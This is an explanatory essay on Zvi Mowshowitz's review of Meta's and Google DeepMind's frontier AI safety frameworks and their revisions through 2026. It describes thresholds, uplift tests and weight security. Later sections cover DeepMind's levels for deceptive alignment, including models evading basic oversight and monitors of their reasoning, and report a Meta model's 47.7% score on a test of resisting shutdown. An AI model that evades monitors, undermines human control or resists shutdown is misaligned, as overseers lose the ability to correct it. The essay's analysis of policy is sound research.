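# Zvi Mowshowitz on Google DeepMind's and Meta's safety frameworks, February 2025

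## What a safety framework is, and how Mowshowitz judged one

In the first week of February 2025, the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz published "On the Meta and DeepMind Safety Frameworks", a long review of two company policies on catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence. Meta, the owner of Facebook, had published its Frontier AI Framework on 3 February, and Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had published version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework the next day. Mowshowitz writes five or more long posts a week for his newsletter, *Don't Worry About the Vase*. The page for *Pick Your Poison*, an August 2026 interview with him on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, describes him as the nearest thing the field has to a running chronicle. He had already reviewed the first version of DeepMind's framework and the equivalent policies of Anthropic and OpenAI, so he had a settled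 idea of what such a policy is for.

### How a safety framework works

A safety framework is a company's published policy stating which dangerous abilities it will test its AI models for and what it will do if it finds them. The idea comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for such abilities. In *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), METR proposed that each developer state how capable a model it could handle safely with its current protections, and at what point it would have to stop deploying or scaling up until those protections improved. Anthropic adopted the first such policy, its Responsible Scaling Policy, the month the paper appeared. METR thought that wide adoption of good policies would significantly reduce the risk of catastrophe. It also expected voluntary promises to fall short, and offered them as a first step that worried companies could take on their own.

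Companies use different terms, but their procedures all have roughly the same four steps. Suppose a company worries that its next model could help someone make a biological weapon. It first names that danger in its policy, along with any others it plans to watch for. In METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), which compares twelve published policies, the most common dangers are biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research itself.

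Next the company sets a threshold, the level of ability or risk at which it has to act. Anthropic's threshold for weapons of this sort is a model that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it. Much of the argument over safety frameworks is about the wording of thresholds, such as how much help is "significant" and what it is compared with. This help is usually called uplift, meaning how much a model improves someone's ability to do a harmful task, measured against a stated alternative.

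Then the company tests the model. One method is the uplift study, which Meta (2025) defines in the appendix to its framework. Some people attempt a task with the model, while a control group has only existing resources such as textbooks, the internet and existing AI models. According to Mowshowitz's earlier review, *On DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework* (2024), OpenAI had promised to test after every doubling of effective compute (roughly, the computation that goes into training, adjusted for better algorithms) and Anthropic after every fourfold increase. The wider the gap between tests, the more a company relies on abilities growing smoothly in between. Testers also have to push the model hard, with whatever tools an attacker might add, or they will underestimate its abilities. METR found some commitment to do this in only seven of the twelve policies.

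The last part of a framework is its safeguards, or mitigations. Some protect the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) from theft. Google DeepMind points out in *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) that anyone with a copy of the weights can remove most of the other safeguards. Other mitigations limit what users can do. The company trains the model to refuse certain requests, filters inputs and outputs, and watches for misuse. If none of this reduces the risk enough, the company holds the model back or stops developing it. METR found conditions for halting deployment in nine of the twelve policies and conditions for halting development in eight.

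Several of these safeguards work only if the model stays on the company's own computers. Meta had released its Llama models with open weights, which anyone can download, and in 2025 it intended to keep doing so. A company cannot recall weights after releasing them, and a filter on its own servers does not affect copies elsewhere. A company with a closed model can tighten its safeguards when it learns of a mistake, but one that releases open weights has to rely almost entirely on the tests it runs before release.

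### The Seoul commitments and the Paris deadline

Until May 2024, each company decided for itself whether to publish a safety framework. On 21 May, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies agreed to publish one, including Google, Meta, Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI, as well as Mistral, Samsung Electronics and Zhipu.ai from outside the United States. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each company to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and give examples. It had to be possible to assess whether a model had crossed a threshold. Each company would also write down what it would do if a model crossed one, and would go ahead only if it judged that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. In the extreme, the companies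 committed "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

These promises were voluntary, and the signatories reserved the right to change their approach as the science developed, provided they told the public what they had changed and why. But each agreed to publish its framework by the next summit, in France. DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025) places that summit in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025.

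That date explains why so many frameworks appeared at once. Meta published its first framework a week before the summit, and Meta's newsroom (2025) presented it as in line with the commitment made at Seoul. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, commended Meta in *Meta's Frontier AI Framework* (2025) for keeping its word but noted that the release was not entirely Meta's choice. Zach Stein-Perlman, who follows AI companies' safety practices, predicted in *Meta Frontier AI Framework* (2025) that several more would appear within the week as companies tried to look as if they were meeting the deadline. Amazon, Microsoft and xAI did then publish theirs, though xAI's was still marked as a draft.

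DeepMind, by contrast, had published version 1.0 of its framework on 17 May 2024, four days before the Seoul announcement. The UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks* asked for new frameworks only from developers that had not already published one. On that reading, the Seoul commitments did not require DeepMind to publish a second version in February. DeepMind still linked its update to Seoul, calling the commitments an important step and hoping the new version would contribute to further progress.

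The series of AI summits began in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England as a meeting about safety, but France renamed its Paris edition the AI Action Summit and shifted the focus towards innovation and growth. In *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* (2025), a commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh recalls that participating organisations had to present the company safety frameworks off site, in hotels around the city. The American vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that he was not there to talk about AI safety, and neither the United States nor Britain signed the closing statement. Mowshowitz concluded in *The Paris AI Anti-Safety Summit* (2025) that the frameworks would probably be the concrete legacy of the whole series. Legislators have since given the frameworks more weight than the summit did. California's Senate Bill 53, which METR quotes,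 requires large developers to publish a framework and comply with it, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) describes a wider tendency in new legislation to treat the frameworks as a way to hold companies to account.

### The standard Mowshowitz applies

Mowshowitz states his standard for a safety framework while discussing Meta's statement that it will consider a model's benefits as well as its risks. A company with a new model is under pressure to go ahead, he argues, and the people in charge will find it easy to justify going ahead when they shouldn't. A framework is useful, in his view, because the company decides in advance, while it can still think calmly, and writes down what precautions it will take and what it will refuse to do.

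A policy of proceeding whenever the upside looks large enough leaves the decision with the same people, under the same pressure, and Mowshowitz expects that in practice they would do whatever suited the company. He does not think Meta would knowingly release something obviously disastrous, because he thinks its leaders are not suicidal and do not want to go bankrupt. But they would avoid such a release even without a framework, so a framework that rules out only what seems "deeply stupid" at the time adds nothing.

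Mowshowitz grants that these decisions involve weighing costs against benefits, and that the right number of expected catastrophes, or even the right probability of human extinction, need not be zero. But he objects to leaving the weighing until the model is ready. For the same reason, he wants a company to commit to a set procedure for changing its framework, at least when it makes the rules more permissive. Otherwise the company can rewrite the policy just when the policy would have stopped it.

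The argument depends heavily on the first premise, which he asserts more than he argues for in this passage. A reader who trusts the company in question could deny it. But a second argument for deciding early applies even if the company is trustworthy. *The current state of RSPs*, a reference post from the period, notes that people who disagree about when warning signs will appear may still be able to agree on the right response to a particular sign.

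DeepMind accepts the principle. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) lists among the core components of any such policy that the developer should "prepare and articulate mitigation plans in advance" of the abilities that call for them. Meta had committed at Seoul to explicit processes for models that reach "pre-defined thresholds". So Mowshowitz is holding both companies to something close to what they had endorsed themselves, and the disagreement is over how much discretion a company can keep and still have a plan.

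He also holds that any published policy is better than none, which is in some tension with the claim that a loose one adds nothing. The two views are compatible because a loose policy may not restrain the company, but it does put the company's intentions on record, where outsiders can argue with them. In his 2024 review, Mowshowitz thanked DeepMind for a first version he found weak and unambitious, reasoning that it is much better to know a company's plans, and to know that they will not be enough, than to know nothing. He repeated the point about Meta in 2025, less graciously. He gives this credit only for candour, and wrote in the 2024 review that a framework is worth nothing if the company does not follow it.

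### Rules that may turn out wrong

Rules written early may be bad rules. Much thinking about AI safety had based its rules on the size of a model's training run, but in the months before February 2025 developers found that they could get large gains by having a finished model do more computation while answering. Semafor's *Google releases new AI safety framework* (2025) noted that R1, a powerful model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, would not have been covered by SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that relied on training size. The reporter concluded that any law passed at that stage would almost certainly soon be out of date, and preferred a framework that keeps changing. Tom Lue, DeepMind's general counsel and head of governance, told Semafor that the company's tests and mitigations had to evolve for the same reason. Google calls its framework exploratory and expects to revise it substantially.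 Meta says much the same of its own, adding that the science of evaluation cannot yet quantify uplift definitively.

The objection has some force against Mowshowitz in particular, because he wants companies to repeat tests on a fixed schedule as training compute grows. A company that tracked only compute could miss improvements from other sources. When DeepMind replaced its fixed testing schedule with a more flexible rule, Mowshowitz acknowledged that a hard-and-fast rule "will sometimes be foolish", but he still counted the change as a step back because he thought hard commitments were necessary at current levels of trust. He would presumably accept more flexibility from a company that had earned more trust.

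Mowshowitz also accepts that a framework may leave some problems unsolved. DeepMind admits that it does not yet know how to handle a model that could undermine human control without its monitors detecting it. He finds this acceptable as long as the company would halt if it reached that point before finding an answer.

Semafor's argument applies more strongly to statutes than to company policies, because legislators are slow to amend a law, while a company can quickly replace its own framework. That ease is part of what worries Mowshowitz. The Seoul signatories promised only to explain such changes publicly. The kind of procedure he asks for would let a company correct a bad threshold while making it harder to drop an inconvenient one, but it wouldn't help the company choose the right threshold.

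By this standard, he judged DeepMind's version 2.0 a definite step forward that still had a long way to go. He judged Meta's framework to be remarkably close to no policy at all, and thought its main merit was that Meta had now more or less admitted this. He considered no company's framework sufficient yet, although he believed OpenAI and Anthropic were further along than DeepMind or Meta.

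## Which dangers count under Meta's framework

Much of Mowshowitz's case against Meta depends on a few definitions. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes it wants to prevent and works backwards to the ways someone could use a model to cause them, which it calls threat scenarios. Other safety frameworks often start from abilities and set out how capable a model can become before it is dangerous. Under Meta's framework, an ability that plays no part in any threat scenario does not count, however alarming it looks on its own.

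### The criteria and the thresholds

An outcome has to meet four criteria, which OpenAI later adopted in similar form:

- **Plausible:** Meta can trace a causal path to the outcome and describe at least one threat scenario along it that testers can simulate.
- **Catastrophic:** the effects would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- **Net new:** nobody can currently bring the outcome about as described (at that scale, at that cost, or with that level of skill) using existing tools and resources.
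- **Instantaneous or irremediable:** the harm arrives at once, or nobody could feasibly stop it from following.

Meta's framework lists six outcomes. The three in cybersecurity are a fully automated break-in at a well-defended company, the automated discovery and use of serious unknown flaws in popular software before anyone can patch them, and widespread economic damage from long-running scams. The other three are people with little or moderate skill obtaining known chemical or biological weapons of medium impact, skilled groups obtaining known high-impact biological weapons, and skilled groups developing new ones.

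Meta then places each model at one of three thresholds. A model is critical if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario and Meta cannot mitigate the risk in the planned deployment. According to the appendix, "uniquely enable" means that the scenario "would not occur without this particular model". Meta says it will stop developing such a model. A model is high if it gives significant uplift towards a threat scenario without fully enabling it, though Meta does not quantify "significant". Meta will not release a high model unless safeguards bring the risk down to moderate. Any other model is moderate, and Meta may release it. Experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final assessment.

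### Too theoretical, or already possible

Mowshowitz argues that the criteria together let Meta dismiss most threats. Meta can call a threat too theoretical if nobody can show how the model would lead directly to a specific catastrophe. If somebody can show this, the threat is probably concrete enough that people could already carry it out by other means, so Meta can say it isn't new.

As a result, Mowshowitz says, the framework leaves out nuclear and radiological weapons, persuasion, and the automation of AI research. The last worries him most, because a model that can do AI research might build a more capable successor, which might build another. Meta mentions automated research only as something that could strengthen a model it is testing for other dangers. As he reads this, a Llama 5 that turned itself into Llama 7 would matter to Meta only if the result made, say, a cyberattack more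 likely. The Center for AI Policy likewise complained that the framework covers only misuse by people, at a time when experts expected AI agents to be a major trend.

Meta's other omissions are easier to defend. Mowshowitz acknowledges that DeepMind left out persuasion too. A commenter on his newsletter doubted that lack of knowledge is what stops people from building nuclear and radiological weapons, since they would also need radioactive or fissile material, which a chatbot can't supply.

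He also overstates how much the "net new" criterion excludes. He reads it as ruling out anything that was already possible, however much easier a model makes it. But Meta's definition refers to scale, cost and the type of attacker. Meta lists long scams, which criminals already run, because a model might run them for much less than the black market charges. It also lists known weapons in the hands of less skilled people. An old crime can therefore count as new if a model makes it sufficiently cheaper or easier.

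Mowshowitz's objection is stronger when applied to the phrase "uniquely enable." The Center for AI Policy asked whether a model would still qualify if another model, or a small group of human experts, could do the same thing, and Meta's definition leaves this unclear. The Center also objected that a model must have all the abilities a scenario requires, so one that helps with a single important step would not qualify. This fairly describes how Meta screens for critical risk, but at the high threshold, significant help with a key task is enough. Mowshowitz noticed this conflict and thought the high threshold would be reasonable if Meta meant what it wrote there.

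### An example: two models that can run scams

Suppose a rival company sells access to a closed model that can run a romance scam from the first message to moving the money. The rival watches for these scams and bans most accounts that try them. Meta then finishes a model with the same ability and plans to release the weights.

Under "uniquely enable", Meta has to ask whether the scams would happen without its model. If scammers can easily get around the rival's safeguards, the scams would happen anyway, so Meta's model is not critical. If the safeguards mostly hold, Meta's model would make the scams possible and could be critical.

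The uplift test has the same ambiguity, because the control group in Meta's uplift studies can use existing AI models. Suppose volunteers with Meta's model complete 80 out of 100 scam tasks. A control group using the rival's model as customers get it, with refusals and bans, might complete 10, so the uplift would be very large and Meta could not release its model. But if testers remove the rival's safeguards to compare the two models' raw abilities, the control group might also complete 80. The uplift would then be zero, Meta's model would be rated moderate, and Meta could release the weights.

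Meta does not specify whether the rival model in the control group would have its safeguards on. It promises to account for how it will deploy its own model, but not for how the rival deploys its model. Zach Stein-Perlman thought Meta could release a model if an existing one was similarly dangerous given how its owner had deployed it, which implies a comparison with safeguards on. Mowshowitz expected Meta to be less careful, and especially worried that it would cite a danger in a competitor's closed system to justify releasing a similar model openly, even though the open release creates risks of its own.

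The release would also affect later tests. Meta's open model would be one of the existing models, available to every future control group with no bans, so the next model would have to be considerably more dangerous to show any uplift. The *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, calls this kind of gradual escalation "risk creep". It also gives the case for a moving baseline, since a fixed one could hold back a careful developer while others go ahead with weaker safeguards. The Forum regards the choice as an open question.

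### Barriers that may not last

When a model appears to uniquely enable a threat scenario, Meta pauses development and checks whether anything else would still prevent the catastrophe. For example, the model might guide a novice through the laboratory work for a weapon, but the novice still could not spread the agent. Meta would then add that barrier to its framework as a new threat scenario and test again, and the model could move from critical to high risk. Mowshowitz asks what Meta would do if the barrier later disappeared, since it cannot take back open weights. He thinks a company has to plan around the barriers that will remain in the future, and he prefers DeepMind's approach of acting well before a model reaches the dangerous level.

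Mowshowitz is right about open weights, but the rule he criticises does less harm than he suggests, because a high rating still bars release. A model moved down to high under this rule can go back into development, but it stays inside the company unless safeguards reduce the risk to moderate. His argument is stronger against Meta's ordinary tests. Meta tests a model with the tools and supporting software that an attacker could find in "the current ecosystem", but people will keep building better tools for years after a release. Mowshowitz wants the tests to account for likely future tools, and for attackers who retrain the model or remove its safeguards.

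### How binding the framework is

Mowshowitz credits Meta for promising to stop development, which is the strongest promise in the document. Stein-Perlman thought Meta could easily avoid ever triggering it. A model is critical only if Meta cannot mitigate the risk "in the proposed deployment context", so Meta could propose a narrower deployment, or point out that very aggressive safeguards would make the model safe, though much less useful.

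Meta also qualifies its promise of security at the critical threshold, where it will protect models against theft as far as is "technically feasible and commercially practicable". A reader of Mowshowitz's review objected that this amounts to protecting models when it suits the company. The clause applies to security and does not weaken the promise to stop. It is still oddly placed, because the promise of security at the high threshold has no such qualification, although models at that threshold are less dangerous.

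Mowshowitz's complaint about weighing benefits is also somewhat too broad. Meta says it will consider benefits as well as risks for models below the critical threshold, so benefits are not supposed to offset the risks of a model that reaches it. He is right that Meta has no fixed procedure for amending the framework. Meta expects to add, remove or update outcomes and threat scenarios as its understanding develops, and it sets no extra requirements for changes that loosen the rules.

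Mowshowitz was wrong that the framework has no section on governance. The copy in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, is labeled "Version 1.1" and dated 3 February 2025, and its second section covers governance and transparency. He doesn't say which version he read, but he discusses sections 2.1.1 to 2.1.3 by number, and in version 1.1 those are parts of a section called "AI governance", so a difference between versions probably doesn't explain the remark. He may have meant that nobody in particular is accountable, which is true. Meta refers to "a leadership team" and senior decision-makers without naming an officer or a committee.

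### Kinder readings

Mowshowitz considered the cyber scenarios a good-faith effort, though he said he was not an expert, and thought the chemical and biological ones were fine for what they covered. He was pleasantly surprised that Meta would test models with their planned form of release in mind, which for Meta usually meant open weights. He also liked that the lowest risk rating is "moderate" rather than "low".

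Aidan O'Gara, replying to Stein-Perlman's post about the framework, was very happy to see it and called it a meaningfully stronger commitment than expected. But O'Gara questioned whether high and critical risk really differ. Attackers have already made biological weapons, as the anthrax attacks showed. O'Gara therefore argued that a model that makes any part of the process cheaper "uniquely enables" an attack on that smaller budget, so a model that looked high risk would have to be classed as critical. Mowshowitz feared that the same phrase would excuse nearly everything. Both readings are possible because Meta does not say how narrowly to describe a scenario. For example, "a biological attack" can already happen, but "a biological attack by three amateurs for $10,000" perhaps cannot.

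Stein-Perlman took a middle view. He thought the cyber thresholds seemed very high and the listed safeguards unpromising, but that Meta was mostly saying it would not release the weights of a dangerous model, and would make the safeguards reasonably hard to bypass if it offered such a model through its own servers. According to the newsletter Asimov's Addendum (2025), starting from outcomes gave Meta more concrete and defensible thresholds, although they covered only a small share of the harm AI could do.

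### The 2026 version

Meta has since replaced the framework with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, which changes both the thresholds and the consequences of reaching them.

| Threshold | February 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Critical | The model would uniquely enable a threat scenario, and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Stop development. | Further development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta cannot mitigate the risk. Develop with mitigations. |
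| High | The model gives significant uplift but does not enable a scenario. Do not release. | Deployment could substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy with mitigations. |
| Moderate | The model gives no significant uplift. Release. | The model could not substantially contribute to a threat scenario. Deploy. |

A model "substantially contributes" if it is a material factor in the outcome, which is a much easier test to meet than being indispensable. The consequences are closer to those in the 2025 version than their softer labels suggest, because that version also let Meta proceed once it had reduced the risk enough. The new version's summary of the critical threshold is more loosely worded, allowing development to continue if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", although the fuller explanation requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower.

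Meta now counts an outcome as net new if people could not bring it about with existing tools "without access to general-purpose AI", so the scam can be net new even if a rival's model already makes it possible. Meta also compares the cost of a scam with what would be feasible without frontier AI. Its open model would be a material factor in the scam and would therefore be rated high risk. To release the weights, Meta would have to show that its safeguards hold up against people who can retrain the model, which is very hard to do. The old problem partly remains, because Meta still defines an uplift study as one whose control group has access to existing AI models.

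Loss of control is now a third area of danger, and it covers much of what Mowshowitz wanted on automated research. In one scenario, AI development speeds up until new abilities appear faster than Meta can test for them. If a model can reliably do software tasks that take a professional two hours or more, Meta tests it more closely, including on whether it can do the work of a senior research engineer at Meta. The framework lists nuclear and radiological risks only as "emerging" ones that need more study. For nuclear weapons, Meta gives the same reason as the commenter on Mowshowitz's newsletter, that access to materials is the main obstacle. Persuasion is still not an area of its own.

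Some thresholds are now numerical. If a model has at least a 75% chance of solving simple hacking challenges of some type within ten tries, Meta provisionally rates it high risk until it has done harder tests. The tests also account for attackers who retrain an open model, as Mowshowitz had asked, but the tests still use only tools from the current ecosystem. Meta has removed the procedure for moving a model from critical to high risk by rewriting the framework, but has kept the phrase "commercially practicable" and the passage on weighing benefits.

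The Chief AI Officer and a Director of Alignment and Risk now assign the thresholds and decide on deployment. Meta must review the framework at least once a year. The same two officers confirm any update, and Meta publishes it with the reasons for the change. Mowshowitz therefore gets a procedure, but it makes loosening the rules no harder than tightening them. Alexandr Wang, the Chief AI Officer, is also not a detached judge, since he runs the laboratory that builds the models, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Debuts First AI Model From New Superintelligence Group* (2026).

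### Llama 4 and Muse Spark

In 2025 Meta said only that it planned to keep sharing information through channels such as research papers and model cards (short technical descriptions). It did not promise to publish the threshold it assigned to each model, so the framework did not require it to show how it had applied its own test when it released Llama 4 with open weights in April 2025.

The new framework requires a report on every frontier release, and Muse Spark was the first model to get one. Meta launched it as a closed model on 8 April 2026, and *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (Meta, 2026) presented the report and the framework together. The 158-page report itself seems to have come out the following week, judging by *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break* (Williams, 2026). That is compatible with the framework, which requires only publication "in a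 timely manner", but outsiders could not examine the evidence before the launch.

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* rated the model high for chemical and biological risk before safeguards, because the company could not rule out that the model could materially contribute to a threat scenario. Meta then added refusals and monitoring for persistent misuse, and lowered the rating to moderate. The deployed system refused 98% of a set of dangerous biology requests, compared with the framework's example standard of 80%.

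Muse Spark came much closer to the limit on a test of agentic misalignment, which concerns behaviour such as a model resisting its own shutdown. It scored 47.7%, and the framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable score. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored zero. The framework is dated one day before the launch, so an outsider can't tell whether Meta chose the limit before it knew the score. Mowshowitz thinks the whole point of a framework is to decide such things in advance. The next version of the model scored 1.1%.

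Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026) also shows the new cyber threshold in use. Meta could not rule out high risk in cybersecurity or in chemistry and biology. As before, it released the model after adding safeguards it judged sufficient. In his weekly post *AI 177 Part 1 Tip of the Iceberg*, Mowshowitz called Muse Spark 1.1 "not frontier" but progress for Meta, a comment on the model's abilities rather than the framework.

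Meta offered both models from its own servers, but Mowshowitz worried most about a dangerous model with open weights. In October 2026 Meta released a more capable model, Muse Wonder. *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had not said whether it would publish the weights. Before Muse Wonder, Meta had published the weights of a smaller model in the family but not those of the flagship.

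## DeepMind's capability levels and the safeguards tied to them

Google DeepMind's framework starts from what a model can do, whereas Meta's works backwards from catastrophes. Mowshowitz first reviewed DeepMind's approach in June 2024, a month after the company published version 1.0 of its framework. He agreed with the verdict in Stein-Perlman's *DeepMind's "Frontier Safety Framework" is weak and unambitious* (2024) and added that the framework had fallen short of his expectations.

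Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024) listed seven dangerous abilities, five levels of protection against theft and four levels of safeguards for released models. It did not specify which safeguards went with which ability. Mowshowitz complained that DeepMind had mitigation levels but no mitigation plans. He also found the thresholds very high. The top one for AI research was full automation at a fraction of the cost of human labour, which he called the singularity, meaning runaway self-improvement. A DeepMind employee who replied to Stein-Perlman said the company wanted to try the framework for a while first, because the science was at an early stage.

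DeepMind also planned to test less often than Anthropic and OpenAI. It aimed to run its tests after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning (further training of an existing model), whereas Anthropic's interval was a fourfold increase in effective compute and OpenAI's was a twofold increase. A new model with 256 times the effective compute of its predecessor would go through eight rounds of tests under OpenAI's rule, four under Anthropic's and three under DeepMind's. Mowshowitz thought a sixfold gap was "at best pushing it", but he doubted that OpenAI would keep its stricter promise, which could mean pausing the training of GPT-5 between four and eight times.

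### From a first warning to a release

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 2.0* (2025) centers on Critical Capability Levels. Each is a level of capability at which a model without safeguards may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. To set a level, the company identifies the main ways a model could cause such harm and determines the minimum capabilities it would need to do so.

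DeepMind then runs early warning tests on its most powerful models. The tests have an alert threshold, set low enough to keep a model from reaching the capability level unnoticed between two rounds of testing. A model that triggers the alert is not necessarily dangerous yet. DeepMind assesses how close the model is to the capability level and draws up a response plan, which goes to one or more internal councils for approval.

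If the model has reached the level, DeepMind develops safeguards and writes a safety case, an assessable argument that they reduce the severe risks to an appropriate level. General release can happen only after a governance body accepts the safety case. DeepMind then updates the case as it tests the safeguards further and learns more about the threats.

Mowshowitz thought any company has to have this plan, but he noticed that DeepMind mentioned red-teaming, in which testers attack the safeguards, only for the period after release. He was right, and version 1.0 had been stricter, since one of its safeguard levels required red-teaming before release. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025), published that September, restored red-teaming before release as one of the tests that go into the safety case. It also extended the approval rule from general release to any external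 deployment, including restricted previews.

DeepMind has not restored the fixed testing intervals that Mowshowitz wanted to keep. In version 2.0 it says only that it intends to test its most powerful models "regularly", as well as any model that might show an exceptional jump in ability. Since version 3.0 it has tied its tests to releases, assessing each new frontier model before the first external deployment and later versions if their abilities have grown materially. This is firmer than "regularly" and would catch improvements that don't come from extra compute, but it doesn't set fixed points for testing during a long training run, which the old rule was meant to do.

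### Five levels of misuse and the security they call for

Mowshowitz's main complaint about version 1.0 was that it didn't link abilities to safeguards. Version 2.0 partly does this by recommending a security level for each of five abilities that people could misuse. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and ML R&D for machine learning research and development.

| Capability level | What the model can do | Compared with | RAND security level |
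|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift 1 | Significantly help an actor with few resources, substantially raising their ability to cause mass casualties | No generative AI | 2 |
| Cyber autonomy 1 | Drastically cut the cost of complete attacks on poorly defended organisations | Not stated | 2 |
| Cyber uplift 1 | Cut the overall cost of high-impact attacks to a tenth or less | AI technology of 2024 | 2 |
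| ML R&D uplift 1 | Substantially speed up AI progress, for example twofold | Progress in 2020–2024 | 3 |
| ML R&D autonomy 1 | Fully automate AI research and development at a competitive cost | People using AI tools | 4 |

The security levels come from RAND, an American research organisation, whose scale for protecting model weights runs up to 5. Higher levels are meant to stop more capable thieves. Google DeepMind gives examples of what each level may involve. Level 2 covers controls on who can reach the model, physical security, secure storage and detection of suspicious activity. Level 3 adds measures to stop any one person from accessing the weights alone and to prevent data from leaving. Level 4 involves isolating the weights, strengthening the data centres and leaving attackers as few ways in as possible. DeepMind adopts RAND's goals for each level but does not commit to RAND's specific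 measures.

Mowshowitz thought these recommendations were too low. He wanted level 2 for every model worth deploying, even a harmless one, and at least level 3 once a model reached any critical capability level. He thought level 4 was roughly reasonable for ML R&D uplift but inadequate for full automation. He pointed out that the lowest step above ordinary practice in version 1.0 had already been close to RAND's level 3.

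A commenter on Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter, who wrote as if they worked at Google, replied that the company was "totally" at level 2 already, though the next level up would take some work. If so, Google already meets the recommendation for three of the five abilities, and a model could become able to help with mass-casualty weapons without Google having to change how it guards its weights.

DeepMind chose level 2 for CBRN because it believes the people who would gain most from such a model have few resources and are unlikely to be able to steal it. This overlooks the possibility that a more capable thief could steal the weights and publish them, although DeepMind itself warns that a leak could be highly damaging. For cyberattacks, DeepMind argues that defences may improve along with the models, and that stricter security hinders innovation. Mowshowitz did not accept the argument about defences.

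In *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (17 April 2026), DeepMind raised the misuse levels to "Security Level 2+", which is closer to the level 3 that Mowshowitz wanted but still below it. The new level adds measures against insiders and well-resourced criminal groups or other non-state attackers, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and a round-the-clock incident response team. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a review by a member of the research group GovAI, welcomed the change as especially valuable when companies are taking insider threats more seriously.

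### What a tenfold saving is measured against

Mowshowitz asked what baseline the cyber levels used to measure cost reductions. He presumed DeepMind meant a world without general access to language models, but worried that it might mean the next best model available. In that case, he argued, a company could approach a very large reduction in separate steps without ever crossing the threshold.

Footnotes in version 2.0 address his point for two of the levels by specifying a baseline. DeepMind measures CBRN uplift against not using generative AI, and cyber uplift against "2024 AI technology and tooling". A fixed baseline matters because it captures gains that accumulate across models. If an attack costs $1 million with 2024 tools and each of three successive models cuts the cost by 60%, the cost falls to $400,000, then $160,000, then $64,000. Each model makes the attack only two and a half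 times cheaper than its predecessor did, which is short of the tenfold threshold, but the third makes it almost sixteen times cheaper than it was in 2024, which crosses the threshold.

So his worry does not apply to cyber uplift, but DeepMind gives no baseline for cyber autonomy, where the model has to reduce costs "drastically". Version 3.0 settled this by measuring all the misuse levels against a world without generative AI. It also merged the two cyber levels into one and removed the factor of ten, so the model now has to give "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale". For AI research, it replaced the twofold acceleration with a substantial acceleration from "historical rates". Google DeepMind (2025) said it had sharpened its definitions, but the old numbers would have been easier for an outsider to check.

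The moving baseline also returned in version 3.0, at a later step. When DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may now take other companies' models into account. If a rival's public model is similarly capable and has weaker safeguards, DeepMind may conclude that its own release adds little risk. In the example above, the third model would still count as dangerous, but DeepMind could release it with weaker safeguards than it would need without such a rival. Mowshowitz had feared something similar from Meta.

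### Autonomy, persuasion and loss of control

Version 1.0 included an autonomy level for models that could acquire resources and use them to run copies of themselves on rented hardware. DeepMind dropped it in version 2.0, explaining in a footnote that the new section on loss of control covered most of the advanced risk, and that misuse of such a model would require no more than level 2 security. Mowshowitz wanted DeepMind to at least test for the ability and think carefully if a model acquired it. The new section covers related skills but has no threshold for this ability.

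Neither version covered persuasion. Mowshowitz assumed in 2024 that DeepMind would fix this, and the apparent insider told him in 2025 that work on it had merely missed the publication deadline. This turned out to be true, and Version 3.0 added a level for harmful manipulation, which covers models that can systematically and substantially change people's beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings. DeepMind labels the level exploratory.

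Mowshowitz was most pleased with the new section on deceptive alignment, DeepMind's term for the risk that an AI system deliberately undermines human control. DeepMind sets two levels for this risk. At the first, a model understands its situation and can evade basic oversight well enough that DeepMind cannot rule out a serious loss of control unless it adds safeguards. DeepMind's safeguard for this level is an automated monitor that reads the model's written reasoning. At the second level, such monitoring is no longer enough, and DeepMind lists the solution as future work.

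Mowshowitz had not seen anything like this in another company's framework, and contrasted it with Meta's requirement of a direct link to a specific catastrophe. He expected monitoring to suffice only for a short time, and warned that relying on it could teach a model to evade detection. He accepted that the second level was still unsolved only on the condition of a commitment to halt if a model reached that level before there was a solution.

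DeepMind made no such commitment. It says that where the available safeguards may not be enough, its response plan "may involve putting deployment or further development on hold". In version 1.0, it wrote that it "would" either put work on hold or adopt additional protocols to keep models from reaching a critical level unprotected. The change from "would" to "may" is a step back that Mowshowitz does not mention, and by his own condition he should not have accepted the second level.

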